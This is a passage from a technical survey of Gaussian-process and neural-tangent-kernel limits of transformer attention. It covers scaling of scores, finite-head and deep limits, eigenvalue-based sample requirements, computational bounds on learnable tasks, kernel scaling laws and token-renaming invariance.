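Random weights can avoid the problem, because the kernel then depends on the average of the product. For example, if a head looks at the left pixel of both patches in half of all draws and at the right pixel of both in the other half, the average product is ½ for each matching pair of pixels and zero for the others. Hron and colleagues use this idea to show that √d scaling can in principle recover a convolutional kernel, given a suitable distribution of scores. Ordinary Gaussian initialisation does not supply that distribution, so the result is about which kernels the formula can express. They consider it relevant because earlier work had found that trained attention layers often learn to do something like convolution.

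Deterministic scores make it easier to say how fast a finite network approaches its limit. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) prove a bound for networks with attention layers whose scores are divided by d. They measure the error in Wasserstein distance, the typical gap between draws from two distributions under the closest possible pairing. The error is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√m over all hidden widths m, including d. If all these widths are equal, halving the bound takes a network four times as wide.

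The constant depends on the architecture and the inputs, and the theorem does not give its value, so one cannot calculate how wide a particular transformer must be. The theorem also requires that no vector produced by a weight matrix is an exact linear combination of the others in the limit. A sequence that repeats a token violates this condition if it has no position vectors to distinguish the copies, unless one merges them. Agazzi and colleagues tested convergence on fully connected, recurrent and residual networks, but not on attention. Their bound does not cover √d scaling, where the scores have a random limit and the proof would need a central limit theorem with an explicit error rate.

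### Keeping √d and adding heads

Hron and colleagues kept the standard scaling and let the number of heads go to infinity together with d and the width. Their theorem assumes that the inputs to the attention layer already converge to a Gaussian process with independent channels, and that the activation function grows no faster than linearly. With all variance parameters set to one, it has two parts. The scores converge to Gaussian variables that are independent between heads, and within a head

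E[g_st(x) g_uv(y)] = C_su(x, y) C_tv(x, y)

The layer's output also converges to a Gaussian process with independent channels, and its covariance is

K_su(x, y) = Σ_t Σ_v C_tv(x, y) E[a_st(x) a_uv(y)]

where a_st(x) is the softmax of the Gaussian scores of x.

The score covariance is a product because the queries and keys are independent. Its first factor compares the positions that supply the queries, and its second compares those that supply the keys. In the output covariance, the values contribute C_tv, and the expectation averages the attention weights over heads. This average applies with infinitely many heads, whereas a layer with one head uses a single random table of weights.

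The proof treats the output as a sum of H terms divided by √H, one term per head. The terms are exchangeable, meaning reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The central limit theorem for exchangeable terms has three main conditions: two different terms must be uncorrelated, their squares must become uncorrelated in the limit, and the third absolute moment must grow more slowly than √H. Heads are needed to satisfy the condition on the squares. Channels within one head share their scores, so their squares stay correlated, as in the one-token example, whereas different heads have independent score matrices and share only the layer's input, whose covariance becomes deterministic as the width grows. Once the output is Gaussian with independent channels, the argument can proceed to the next layer.

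The expectation over softmax weights has no known closed form. With the score itself as the weight, the formula for the score covariance gives

K_su(x, y) = C_su(x, y) Σ_t Σ_v C_tv(x, y)²

so attention multiplies each similarity between positions by a single number, which depends on how similar the two sequences are overall. For one token, this is C³. Hron and colleagues derive the NTK at the starting weights in the same limit. If Θ is the NTK of the layers below, the one-token NTK becomes 4C³ + 3C²Θ. Each of the four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O contributes C³, and the last term passes the lower layers' NTK through the derivative of C³.

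For softmax, a rough approximation is available when the sequences are long. Suppose that the tokens have unit variance and are nearly uncorrelated within each sequence. The denominator of the softmax is then close to T√e, and averaging the numerators gives

E[a_st(x) a_uv(y)] ≈ exp(C_su(x, y) C_tv(x, y))/T²

Uniform averaging would have 1 in place of the exponential, so random softmax attention gives extra weight to pairs of positions t and v with similar content if the querying positions s and u are also similar. Within a single sequence, the output variance at one position is about e/T, compared with 1/T for uniform averaging.

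Exact values require numerical integration or sampling. Neural Tangents, a software library that computes such kernels, returns an error when asked for the √d kernel with softmax, according to its documentation for *neural_tangents.stax.GlobalSelfAttention*. For softmax, the library implements the version that divides by d and ties W_Q to W_K.

Two sequences of length T have 2T² scores in total, so sampling the scores by factoring their full covariance matrix would take on the order of T⁶ operations. Because the covariance has a product form, on the order of T³ operations are enough. One collects the similarities within and between the two sequences into a 2T × 2T matrix, factors it as RRᵀ, and draws a 2T × 2T matrix Z of standard normal numbers. The two T × T diagonal blocks of RZRᵀ then have the right joint distribution.

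Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, use this product structure to bound the number of operations a kernel prediction needs. With P training examples and N random samples, a prediction takes on the order of PNT³ operations and has an error of order √(P/N). For fixed N, the number of operations grows linearly with depth, but the error can grow exponentially. A forward pass through an ordinary transformer takes on the order of T² operations, so predicting with the kernel is slower than running the network.

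Other architectures also have a Gaussian limit only as the number of heads goes to infinity, for the same reason. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) studies four examples, all of which apply attention to the nodes of a graph.

### How well attention kernels classified images and reviews

In 2020, Hron and colleagues tested attention kernels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Their kernels correspond to infinitely wide networks with eight convolutional layers, one attention layer and a linear output. They turned the classes into numerical targets and made predictions with the closed formula for kernel regression, so they did not train a network. They chose the settings using a subset of 6,000 training images. For comparison, they used earlier results for kernels that average over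 the whole image or over small neighbourhoods. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Kernel | NNGP | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling or attention | 65.54 | 66.27 |
| Global average pooling | 77.85 | 77.39 |
| Local average pooling | 80.36 | 79.71 |
| Softmax attention, scores divided by d | 80.55 | 79.93 |
| Residual attention | 80.72 | 80.10 |

The best attention kernel beat global pooling by almost three points but local pooling by only 0.36. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the 0.36-point gap is weak evidence that the attention kernel is better than local pooling.

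Neither attention kernel in the table uses standard scaling with softmax. The softmax version relies on tied query and key matrices, and its position vectors have a covariance that decays with the distance between pixels. The residual version, which scored highest, has the form αC + (1 − α)RCRᵀ, where α is a constant and R depends only on the distances between pixels. It therefore mixes nearby pixels in the same way for every image, so its closeness to local pooling is not surprising.

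Hron and colleagues also trained finite networks on CIFAR-10. With layer normalisation after the attention layer, the best validation accuracy was 71.7% with softmax and 79.6% with the scores themselves as weights. The choice between the two made almost no difference in their kernel experiments.

The second test was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Each word was represented by a pretrained vector of 300 numbers. A kernel with softmax attention, again with scores divided by d, reached 86.09% accuracy, compared with 85.82% for a kernel that averaged the word vectors and passed the result through fully connected layers. Linear regression on the average reached 84.98%. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the attention kernel's lead over the averaging kernel is again small.

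More structure helped when the word vectors were worse. With vectors of 50 numbers and only 3,200 training reviews, the NNGP kernel with attention reached 80.88%, against 74.44% for averaging followed by fully connected layers. A convolutional kernel did about as well, at 81.00%, so the gain was not specific to attention. Trained networks had reached 97.4% on IMDb by then, and Hron and colleagues offered their figures as a baseline for later work on kernels.

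### The limit with finitely many heads

Real transformers have a limited number of heads. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, therefore kept both the standard scaling and a fixed number of heads H, and let only the width grow. They proved that the outputs of the layer at all T positions converge jointly to

Y_s = Σ_h Σ_t softmax_t(G_s1^(h), …, G_sT^(h)) U_t^(h)

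where h runs over the heads. The limiting scores G are jointly Gaussian with the covariance that Hron and colleagues found. The variables U are the limits of the values after multiplication by W_O. They are also Gaussian, and their covariance between positions is proportional to C. Scores and values from different heads are independent.

The scores G are also independent of the values U, even though both come from the same input vectors. In the limit, G and U depend on those vectors only through the covariance C, which is no longer random, and they use different weight matrices. Y is therefore exactly Gaussian given the scores, and its overall distribution is the mixture described earlier. Dividing by √H and letting H grow recovers the infinite-head limit.

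The proof starts from Yang's result that averages over the coordinates of ordinary layers converge to constants. Sakai and colleagues first use it to show that the finite network's scores converge to the Gaussian scores G. They then show that the average of any smooth, bounded function over the attention layer's coordinates converges to an expectation given G. To do this, they replace the average with an expectation given the network's actual scores, then replace those scores with their Gaussian limits. The error from each replacement vanishes as the width grows. The limit is a random variable rather than a constant because it still depends on G.

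The theorem does not apply when the query and key matrices are tied. If W_Q = W_K, a token's score with itself is |q|²/√d, which grows like √d, so the scores have no finite limit under standard scaling.

Sakai and colleagues simulated layers with two heads on sequences of four uncorrelated tokens, and compared the output distribution with the theory at widths of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. They estimated each distribution from 50,000 samples, repeated the comparison ten times, and measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence fell steadily as the width grew. At width 256, the outputs of layers with one head and with 256 heads closely matched the predictions. The scores under √d scaling had the predicted spread, while those divided by d were already concentrated near zero.

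The theorem assumes that every head has square weight matrices as wide as the network, whereas real heads are much narrower. Sakai and colleagues therefore also simulated heads of dimension 64, using 1, 4 and 16 heads at network widths of 64, 256 and 1,024. The predictions still matched well. This suggests that the restriction to square matrices matters little in practice, though all the simulations used random weights and very short sequences.

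Sakai and colleagues argue that the infinite-head limit approximates real attention poorly, but the size of the error depends on the number of heads and on the inputs. In the example with two uncorrelated tokens, the output variance of one head is random, with a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean. Averaging over H heads divides this by √H, which leaves about 2% for the 96 heads of GPT-3. The infinite-head formula is therefore quite accurate for a single layer with 96 heads, but inaccurate for layers with one or two heads, especially if the scores vary widely.

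The finite-head problem is open for networks with several attention layers. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a deterministic covariance, but the second layer would receive inputs whose covariance is random.

### When depth grows with width

All of these limits keep the number of layers fixed while the width grows. Each layer of a finite network makes a small random change to the covariance, and in a deep network these changes can add up.

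A linear network without attention shows the size of the effect. Let every layer multiply its input by an independent m × m Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/m. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/m. A final layer of Gaussian weights turns the vector into one number. After L layers, the excess kurtosis of this number is

3[(1 + 2/m)^L − 1] ≈ 3(e^(2L/m) − 1)

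Ten layers of width 1,000 give about 0.06, and a hundred layers of width 100 give about 19. In this example the ratio of depth to width determines how far the output is from Gaussian.

Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, studied attention in the limit where depth and width grow in proportion. Ordinary softmax attention has no useful limit of this kind. For small scores, softmax is approximately 1/T plus a correction proportional to the scores. The 1/T term mixes all T tokens equally in every layer, and lowering the scores does not remove it. Over many layers, the token vectors become almost parallel (rank collapse), so the network can hardly distinguish the tokens, and the gradients for W_Q and W_K vanish.

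They therefore changed the table of attention weights to

A = I + softmax(g/(τ₀√m)) − (1/T)11ᵀ

where I is the identity, 11ᵀ is a table of ones and τ₀ is a constant. Subtracting 1/T removes the uniform mixing, and adding the identity makes each token mostly keep its own value. The extra √m makes the scores small enough that one layer changes the covariance only slightly. If d grows in proportion to m, these scores have the same order of magnitude as under Yang's scaling. They still tend to zero in each layer, but the number of layers grows too, so their combined effect does not disappear.

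Let V be the T × T covariance matrix of the tokens. One layer shifts V by an average amount proportional to 1/m and adds a random change proportional to 1/√m. After a number of layers proportional to m, both contributions are of order one. Noci and colleagues proved that V converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation

dV = b(V)dt + Σ(V)^(1/2)dB

where t is the layer number divided by m, b is the average drift, Σ sets the size of the noise, and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The result needs skip connections with constant strengths λ and γ, where λ² + γ² = 1. A smaller γ, which reduces the contribution of each new layer, weakens both drift and noise. They also derived the equation for a full transformer with MLP layers, by adding the drift and noise terms of the two kinds of layer.

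The output is Gaussian given the final V, but V remains random in the limit. Two infinitely large networks with different random weights therefore give different similarities for the same tokens, so no single formula gives the kernel. The theorem describes the tokens of one sequence, and a kernel between two sequences would require tracking both jointly. The theorem also holds only while V stays below some bound, because the drift is cubic in V and the equation might not have a solution for all time.

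In simulations with width 200 and 150 layers, the average correlation between tokens approached 1 with standard attention but not with the modified version. The predicted distribution of correlations was close to that of the finite networks. Noci and colleagues could make V blow up only with unrealistically long input vectors and a large γ. In brief training runs on language, the modified transformer learned about as fast as a well-tuned standard one, even without layer normalisation.

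For residual networks without attention, Hayou and Yang showed that multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/√L makes the limiting covariance deterministic, and that the limit is the same whether depth or width goes to infinity first. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) points out that such results are for settings without interaction, whereas the tokens in a transformer influence each other through attention.

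Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, allow for this interaction. They keep the dimension of the tokens fixed, normalise each token to unit length after every layer, and let the depth L grow. Each layer adds η times the average output of H random heads. How much randomness survives depends on

η²Lσ²/H

where σ² measures how much the heads' outputs vary. If this quantity tends to zero, the tokens follow an ordinary differential equation, and every large network behaves alike. If it stays constant, they follow a stochastic equation in which the same noise acts on all tokens, since all of them pass through the same random weights. If it grows, noise dominates. More heads reduce the randomness here too, and more layers increase it unless η shrinks fast enough. For Gaussian weights with mean zero, the average effect of a layer vanishes, so the tokens barely move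 unless the noise survives. They can nevertheless cluster together as depth grows, even though each layer has new, independent weights.

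## Predicted data requirements in the kernel limit

A formula for the kernel of a random transformer is useful mainly because it can be used to find the kernel's eigenvalues. If training leaves the kernel fixed, these eigenvalues determine how many examples the network needs to learn a given target function.

### Eigenvalues and the number of examples

An eigenfunction φ of a kernel k is a function that the kernel only rescales when one averages over the data:

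E_Y[k(X, Y)φ(Y)] = λφ(X)

Here X and Y are inputs from the training distribution, and λ now denotes an eigenvalue instead of the ridge penalty. We can choose the eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … so that E[φᵢφⱼ] is one when i = j and zero otherwise. The kernel is then k(X, Y) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(X)φᵢ(Y), and its eigenvalues sum to the average of k(X, X).

Write the target as g = Σᵢ gᵢφᵢ and the prediction as f = Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared error on N examples plus σ² times the size of f, where σ² is the noise variance. In terms of the coefficients, this size is Σᵢ fᵢ²/λᵢ, so functions with small eigenvalues are expensive. For large N, the total squared error is close to N times its average over the distribution, which is NΣᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² plus a constant for the noise. Each coefficient can then be found separately, by minimising

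N(fᵢ − gᵢ)² + σ²fᵢ²/λᵢ

Setting the derivative to zero gives

fᵢ = gᵢ · λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²/N)

The fraction is the learnability of φᵢ, the share of that component of the target that the trained model reproduces. It equals ½ at N = σ²/λᵢ, about 0.09 at a tenth as many examples, and about 0.91 at ten times as many, so the model learns φᵢ at around σ²/λᵢ examples. With σ² = 1, that is about a hundred examples for an eigenvalue of 0.01 and about ten thousand for an eigenvalue of 0.0001. The model cannot learn a component with a zero eigenvalue from any amount of data.

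*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) defines learnability for kernel ridge regression and proves a conservation law. The learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions sum to at most N, and to exactly N when the penalty is zero. Raising one eigenvalue while the others stay the same can therefore only lower the learnability of the other eigenfunctions. The simple formula above leaves out this effect and fails when the noise is small. At σ² = 0, it gives every function a learnability of one after a single example. If the eigenvalues add up to one and σ² is at least one, the formula's values sum to at most N, because each value λ/(λ + σ²/N) is at most Nλ/σ².

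### Why reordering the context forces equal eigenvalues

*Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) applies this reasoning to a single transformer block without skip connections or layer normalisation. The network takes T context tokens and a last token, and predicts the next token from its output at the last position. Training uses squared loss, weight decay and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. With suitable settings, this procedure samples networks from a Bayesian posterior. In the limit of infinitely many heads, the average output of these networks is the kernel ridge regression prediction with the NNGP kernel, even though training changes all the weights.

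The kernel is the average of f(X)f(Y) over random weights and random position vectors. The weight matrices are the same at every position, and the position vectors of the context are independent draws from one distribution. Reordering the context positions of X and Y in the same way has the same effect as reordering the position vectors, and every order of those vectors is equally likely. The average therefore does not change:

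k(πX, πY) = k(X, Y)

for every permutation π of the T context positions. The last token is an exception because it supplies the query and has its own position vector. This position-permutation symmetry is different from token-renaming invariance, which changes the tokens and leaves the positions alone. It also holds only for the average over networks. One network with particular position vectors can tell its positions apart, and training can make it depend on word order.

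Suppose that the data have the same symmetry, so that reordering a context does not change its probability. If φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, then

E_Y[k(X, Y)φ(πY)] = E_Y[k(πX, πY)φ(πY)] = E_Y[k(πX, Y)φ(Y)] = λφ(πX)

The first step uses the symmetry of the kernel, and the second uses the symmetry of the data. So the reordered function is also an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue, as is any sum of such reorderings.

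With a vocabulary of two tokens, coded as s = +1 and s = −1, the total s₁ + … + s_T does not change under reordering, so it can have its own eigenvalue. Reordering can turn the difference s₁ − s₂ into s₃ − s₇ or any other difference of two positions. These differences span a space of dimension T − 1, and all functions in it must share an eigenvalue. This space is called an irreducible representation of the permutation group because reordering maps it into itself and it contains no smaller space with this property. The same kind of space can occur more than once, and the copies may then mix, but each resulting eigenvalue is still shared by a whole block of functions.

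The size of a block limits its eigenvalue. If the kernel is scaled so that k(X, X) averages one, the eigenvalues add up to one. None of them is negative, so a block of dimension D has an eigenvalue of at most 1/D, and learning a function in it takes at least about σ²D examples. For functions that multiply k tokens, the largest block has dimension

D_k = C(T, k) − C(T, k − 1)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of T. For fixed k, this grows as T^k. With T = 100 and σ² = 1:

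| Example of a function in the block | Dimension | Minimum number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ + … + s₁₀₀ | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ − s₂ | 99 | about 100 |
| (s₁ − s₂)(s₃ − s₄) | 4,850 | about 5,000 |
| (s₁ − s₂)(s₃ − s₄)(s₅ − s₆) | 156,750 | about 160,000 |

The product s₃s₇, which records whether positions 3 and 7 hold the same token, is one of 4,950 such products. If the tokens are independent and equally likely, 98% of its squared length is in the block of dimension 4,850. Learning to check whether two particular positions match therefore takes thousands of examples in this limit, although the check itself is trivial to compute. Doubling the context to 200 tokens raises the two middle dimensions to 199 and 19,700.

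### A kernel simple enough to solve

These figures are minimums, and the actual eigenvalues can be much smaller. Lavie and colleagues solved a version of the model in which attention divides the scores by the sequence length in place of softmax, and the MLP is linear. Up to a constant and some small terms, the kernel is

k(X, Y) = [x_last = y_last] · (1/T²) Σ_a Σ_b ([x_a = y_b] + [a = b])²

where a square bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. Expanding the square turns the double sum into

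Σ_a Σ_b [x_a = y_b] + 2Σ_a [x_a = y_a] + T

The first term depends only on how often each token occurs in the two contexts and can be as large as T². The second counts the positions where the contexts agree and is at most 2T. The kernel therefore compares sequences mostly by their token counts.

Suppose T = 100, the last token is always the same, and the context tokens are independent and equally likely. With the eigenvalues rescaled to sum to one, the constant function has eigenvalue 0.97, the total has 0.0095, and each of the 99 differences between positions has 0.00019. At σ² = 1, learning the total takes about 105 examples and learning a difference takes about 5,350, over fifty times the minimum of 99.

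### Tests on hidden Markov data, finite networks and text

Lavie and colleagues used sequences from hidden Markov models, whose token probabilities depend on an unobserved state. Each model alternated between two states, emitting the first of two tokens with probability p in one state and q in the other. Both p and q varied between sequences, so a good predictor had to estimate them from the context. Only positions with the same hidden state are interchangeable, so one can reorder the odd positions among themselves, and likewise the even positions.

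The smaller symmetry was still enough to solve the model. At T = 100 the simplified network can express 202 independent functions, which split into six symmetric ones and four blocks of dimension 49. The eigenvalues of the six symmetric functions come from two 3 × 3 matrices. The target involves only these six functions, and two of their eigenvalues fall as 1/T. The number of examples the network needs to make full use of its context therefore grows in proportion to the context's length.

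The predicted losses agreed well with exact Gaussian-process inference, including on a shifted test set. Training used values of p between 0.40 and 0.43 and of q between 0.50 and 0.53, while the test set used the whole range from 0 to 1. This comparison tests the approximations in the calculation but not the infinite limit, which both sides assume. With a nonlinear MLP in place of the linear one, exact inference still learned the relevant functions at nearly the same rates.

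Lavie and colleagues also trained a finite network, with a nonlinear MLP but still without softmax, by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on 8,000 sequences. Both p and q were below 0.4 in training. The outputs followed the Gaussian-process predictions closely, and accuracy declined only slightly for target values above about 0.8. So the limit can describe a real training run for a small network on an easy task. They leave open whether it can also describe the training of large transformers.

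In measurements of softmax attention's spectrum at several context lengths T, the eigenvalues of symmetric functions stayed constant as T grew, and those of the next block fell as 1/T, the slowest fall its dimension allows. If this scaling holds, the number of examples a softmax network needs to learn the hidden Markov target does not depend on T. A fully connected network needs a number proportional to T because nothing in its architecture makes it treat positions alike.

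The assumption of symmetric data is the most questionable one, because word order matters in language. It was tested by applying a Fourier transform over positions to the correlations between tokens in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Frequency zero corresponds to the total and the other frequencies span the block of differences, so exact symmetry would make the correlation matrices at all nonzero frequencies identical. The sampled matrices were very similar, and they differed from the one at frequency zero. Part of this agreement is automatic, because each token's correlation with itself contributes the same amount at every frequency. The test also covers only first-order functions of the context, such as copying an earlier token. Finding a repeated word and copying its successor is a second-order function, and second-order correlations were left for later work.

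A partial result covers asymmetric data. Suppose φ has eigenvalue λ under some symmetric distribution, and the network trains on N examples from another distribution with φ as the target. The learnability of φ, measured on the symmetric distribution, is at most λN/σ² times the average of φ² over the training set. The minimum number of examples therefore also applies to asymmetric training data, but only for performance on the symmetric distribution, which could be random strings instead of text.

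The argument also depends on the architecture. In a deeper model with causal attention, earlier positions have their own queries and attend to different parts of the context, so they are no longer interchangeable. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by fixed angles at each position, make attention scores depend on the distance between positions and break the symmetry even in a single block.

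### Which algorithms an infinite transformer can learn

A function can be easy to compute but need many examples to learn, as with the product of two tokens. Davidovich and Ringel studied the opposite limitation, asking how much computation a task can require before an infinitely wide transformer cannot learn it, even approximately. Such a network can represent practically any function, so the limit must come from learning.

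They consider tasks with instances of every size T, such as sorting a list of T numbers. A transformer captures a task if it passes the following test for every small error rate δ:

1. Train it on a fixed number of examples of size at most T₀.
2. For a larger size T, fine-tune it on at most C₀ log(T/T₀) further examples.
3. The result must be correct on more than a fraction 1 − δ of random instances of size T.

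The constants T₀ and C₀ and the initial number of examples may depend on δ, but not on T. Increasing T from T₀ = 50 to 10,000 allows 5.3C₀ more examples. Davidovich and Ringel considered a constant allowance too strict, because attention spreads over more tokens as the input grows and may need some recalibration. An allowance that grows as a power of T would be too generous, since the network could relearn the task at every size.

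The bound follows from the number of operations needed for a kernel prediction, about PST³ for P training examples and S random samples. For a task to count as captured, P can grow only as log T, and keeping the error small requires S to grow in proportion to P. The total is therefore about T³ (log T)² operations. This means an infinite transformer in the kernel regime can capture a task only if some algorithm solves most instances in about T³ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

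The bound improves to about T² if a finite network approximates the infinite one closely enough that the gap between their outputs shrinks in proportion to P^γ/n, where n measures network size and γ is a constant. Davidovich and Ringel prove a version of this condition for the NNGP kernel, with γ = 5, and assume it for the NTK and for networks that learn features. Under this assumption, feature learning may reduce the number of examples a task needs but does not let the network capture tasks that require more computation.

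They then tested six tasks with finite transformers and standard training:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token (induction) | Captured |
| Sort a list | Captured |
| Find a three-letter pattern in a string | Captured on average, but individual runs varied |
| Length of the shortest path between two nodes of a graph | Not captured |
| Smallest cut that separates two nodes | Not captured |
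| Decide whether a string belongs to a context-free grammar | Not captured |

The induction network had two layers and extrapolated from sequences of 50 tokens to sequences of 10,000. For the two graph problems, the number of extra examples grew faster than logarithmically, and deeper networks, some with 40 layers, did not solve the problem.

The bound does not explain most of this pattern. On the random graphs in these experiments, finding the shortest path takes about T log T steps and finding the smallest cut about T² log T, so both tasks are within the bound, yet the networks failed to capture them. Davidovich and Ringel point out that an upper bound does not guarantee capture below it, and they conjecture that the kernel gives most of its weight to simple functions of a few tokens. They present the failure on grammars as a success of the T² bound, but this requires that no method can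 recognise most of these strings in about T² steps. The standard parsing algorithm takes about T³ steps, so the task is within the T³ bound, which does not need the extra assumption.

The induction result also shows how much the symmetry bound depends on the position vectors. If the vectors are independent and random, position 7 is no more similar to position 8 than to position 70, and the network has to learn from examples which positions are neighbours. Functions of neighbouring pairs are almost entirely in the block whose dimension grows as T²/2, so the number of examples would have to grow at least that fast. The induction network needed only logarithmically many examples, but it used rotary encodings, and its kernel may have changed during training.

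### Scaling laws from a kernel spectrum

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data or compute, a relationship called a scaling law. Kernel regression also produces a scaling law when the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law. This result goes back to work by Caponnetto and De Vito in 2007, and *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) bases its account of transformers on it.

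Let ρ be the ridge penalty per example, so that learnability is λ/(λ + ρ), and let the i-th eigenvalue be proportional to i^(−β) with β > 1. The error has two parts. The model misses the functions with eigenvalues below ρ, which costs about ρ^(2s), where a larger s means that the target depends more on functions with large eigenvalues. It also fits noise in the functions with eigenvalues above ρ. There are about ρ^(−1/β) of these, and each costs σ²/N. The sum

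ρ^(2s) + (σ²/N)ρ^(−1/β)

is smallest when ρ is proportional to N^(−1/(2s + 1/β)), and the error then falls as N^(−α) with

α = 2s/(2s + 1/β)

The paper gives the eigenvalues as i^(−1/β), but the result requires i^(−β). It also requires s ≤ 1, because ridge regression does not benefit from a larger s. With s = ½, the exponent α is 0.55 for β = 1.2, 0.67 for β = 2 and 0.83 for β = 5. Ten times as much data then divides the error by 3.5, 4.6 or 6.8, respectively. In a mixture of data sources, the source with the flattest spectrum determines the exponent.

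To apply this to transformers, Bi and Calhoun assume that the NTK has a power-law spectrum and that stopping training early has the same effect as a ridge penalty. When training changes the kernel, they assume that the change is gradual and that the spectrum stays between two power laws, which confines α to an interval. If training makes the spectrum steeper, α improves. They concede that the kernel of a real transformer often changes more abruptly, and that they neither derive β from the attention mechanism nor test their predictions on real data. Their experiments use synthetic data with a chosen spectrum. The formula can't predict α for a transformer until someone measures or derives β.

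*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* shows that, in its nearly lazy setting, the error first falls exponentially with compute and then as compute to the power −1/7. For N examples, the proof requires on the order of N³ parameters and N³ training time. Compute is the product of parameters, training time and examples, so it grows as N⁷, while the error falls as 1/N. Halving the error therefore takes 128 times as much compute. The exponent would change if a better proof needed smaller models or less training.

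The theory requires the width of the network to grow at least as the cube of the number of examples and exponentially with the dimension of the token vectors. Attention scores are also divided by the square root of this very large width, so they start close to zero, and they stay there because the network's weights barely move. The attention weights therefore remain almost uniform throughout training, so we can learn little from the result about attention that selects tokens by content.

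In a test on a language model with 70 million parameters, the fitted exponent was −0.087, compared with the predicted −0.143. At the fitted exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 18%, rather than the predicted 28%. The theorem is about squared error and the experiment measured cross-entropy, so the paper treats only the qualitative pattern as a test. It did find an early phase that fits an exponential and a later one that fits a power law. It also found that more data can stop helping when the share of corrupted tokens rises with the size of the data set, though many other theories would predict the same. The paper concedes that feature learning could improve on its law, and it cites earlier experiments in which NTK predictors gave the wrong scaling exponents.

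*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws even for data with no power-law structure in their correlations, which casts doubt on the common suggestion that the power law comes from the data. The exponents changed steadily as the training text became simpler, from samples of a four-layer transformer down to sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. A kernel explanation could still be right, because the kernel's spectrum depends on the architecture as well as the data. In the worked case above, even independent tokens gave eigenvalues that differed by a factor of about 5,000. But these results mean that a power law in the spectrum cannot be assumed from the statistics of language, and would have to be derived from the network or measured.

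## Kernels that respect the renaming of tokens

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to test strings from the same distribution as the training strings. Some rules should also hold for strings made of tokens that never occurred in training. Whether a network with a fixed kernel can learn such a rule depends on how the kernel behaves when we swap the names of tokens.

### Templates

A program that assigns 1 to one variable and −1 to another, and then prints the first, prints 1 whatever names the programmer chose. Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe rules of this kind with templates, which are strings that contain placeholders. Two templates cover this program and its counterpart:

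α=1; β=−1; print(α)  with label +1
α=1; β=−1; print(β)  with label −1

The simplest example is the same/different task, which has the templates αα with label +1 and αβ with label −1. Training strings include AA, BB and AB, and a model that has learned the rule must give +1 to CC and −1 to CD.

A string matches a template if it replaces each placeholder with a different token, none of which already appears in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST but not QQQST, which uses Q for both placeholders, or QQSST, which uses S for β. Word problems fit this format ("If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", with label 5), and so do many intelligence test items. One such item, in which the test-taker completes a row of three symbols, requires 144 templates. Boix-Adserà and colleagues assume that no string matches two templates, because its correct label would then be ambiguous.

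### What renaming invariance requires

A kernel is invariant under token renaming if K(π(x), π(y)) = K(x, y) for every permutation π of the vocabulary. For example, K(AB, BC) must equal K(PQ, QR).

Random embeddings produce this invariance just as random position vectors produce the reordering symmetry of the previous section. If the rows of the embedding table are independent draws from one distribution, renaming the tokens of both strings only reorders the rows, so the NNGP kernel and the average NTK at the starting weights stay the same. The kernel of a single finite network is only approximately invariant. If each embedding has d independent entries of variance 1/d, the inner product of two different embeddings has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.09 for d = 128, so some tokens start out slightly more alike than others.

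Training can destroy the independence of the embeddings. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, study the output vectors of tokens that never occur as labels. They prove that one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − η(w − r²p)

where η is the learning rate, w is the weight decay, r bounds the length of the last hidden vector, and p is the largest probability that the network gives to either token on the training data. As the network fits the data, p falls towards zero, and every step then brings the vectors closer together. With w = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the distance shrinks by about 63% in 10,000 steps. Many transformers use one table for both embeddings and output vectors, so unseen tokens also become nearly identical as inputs, and a string of two different unseen tokens looks almost like one token repeated. Lazić and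 colleagues observed this collapse in small transformers trained with the AdamW optimiser and among the 99 unused tokens of Google's Gemma 3 models. The results below assume random embeddings, so they do not carry over directly to such networks.

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) instead design a transformer that is exactly invariant to renaming, so its symmetry does not depend on random starting weights.

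If a kernel K is invariant to renaming tokens, K(x, y) depends only on which positions in x and y hold equal tokens. To see why, suppose x and y have length T, and another pair x′ and y′ has equal tokens at exactly the same positions, both within each string and across the two. We can map the token at each position of x and y to the token at the same position of x′ and y′. This map sends each token to only one token, because positions that agree in the first pair also agree in the second, and it keeps different tokens different, because positions that differ in the first pair also differ in the second. The map is therefore a renaming, so K(x, y) = K(x′, y′).

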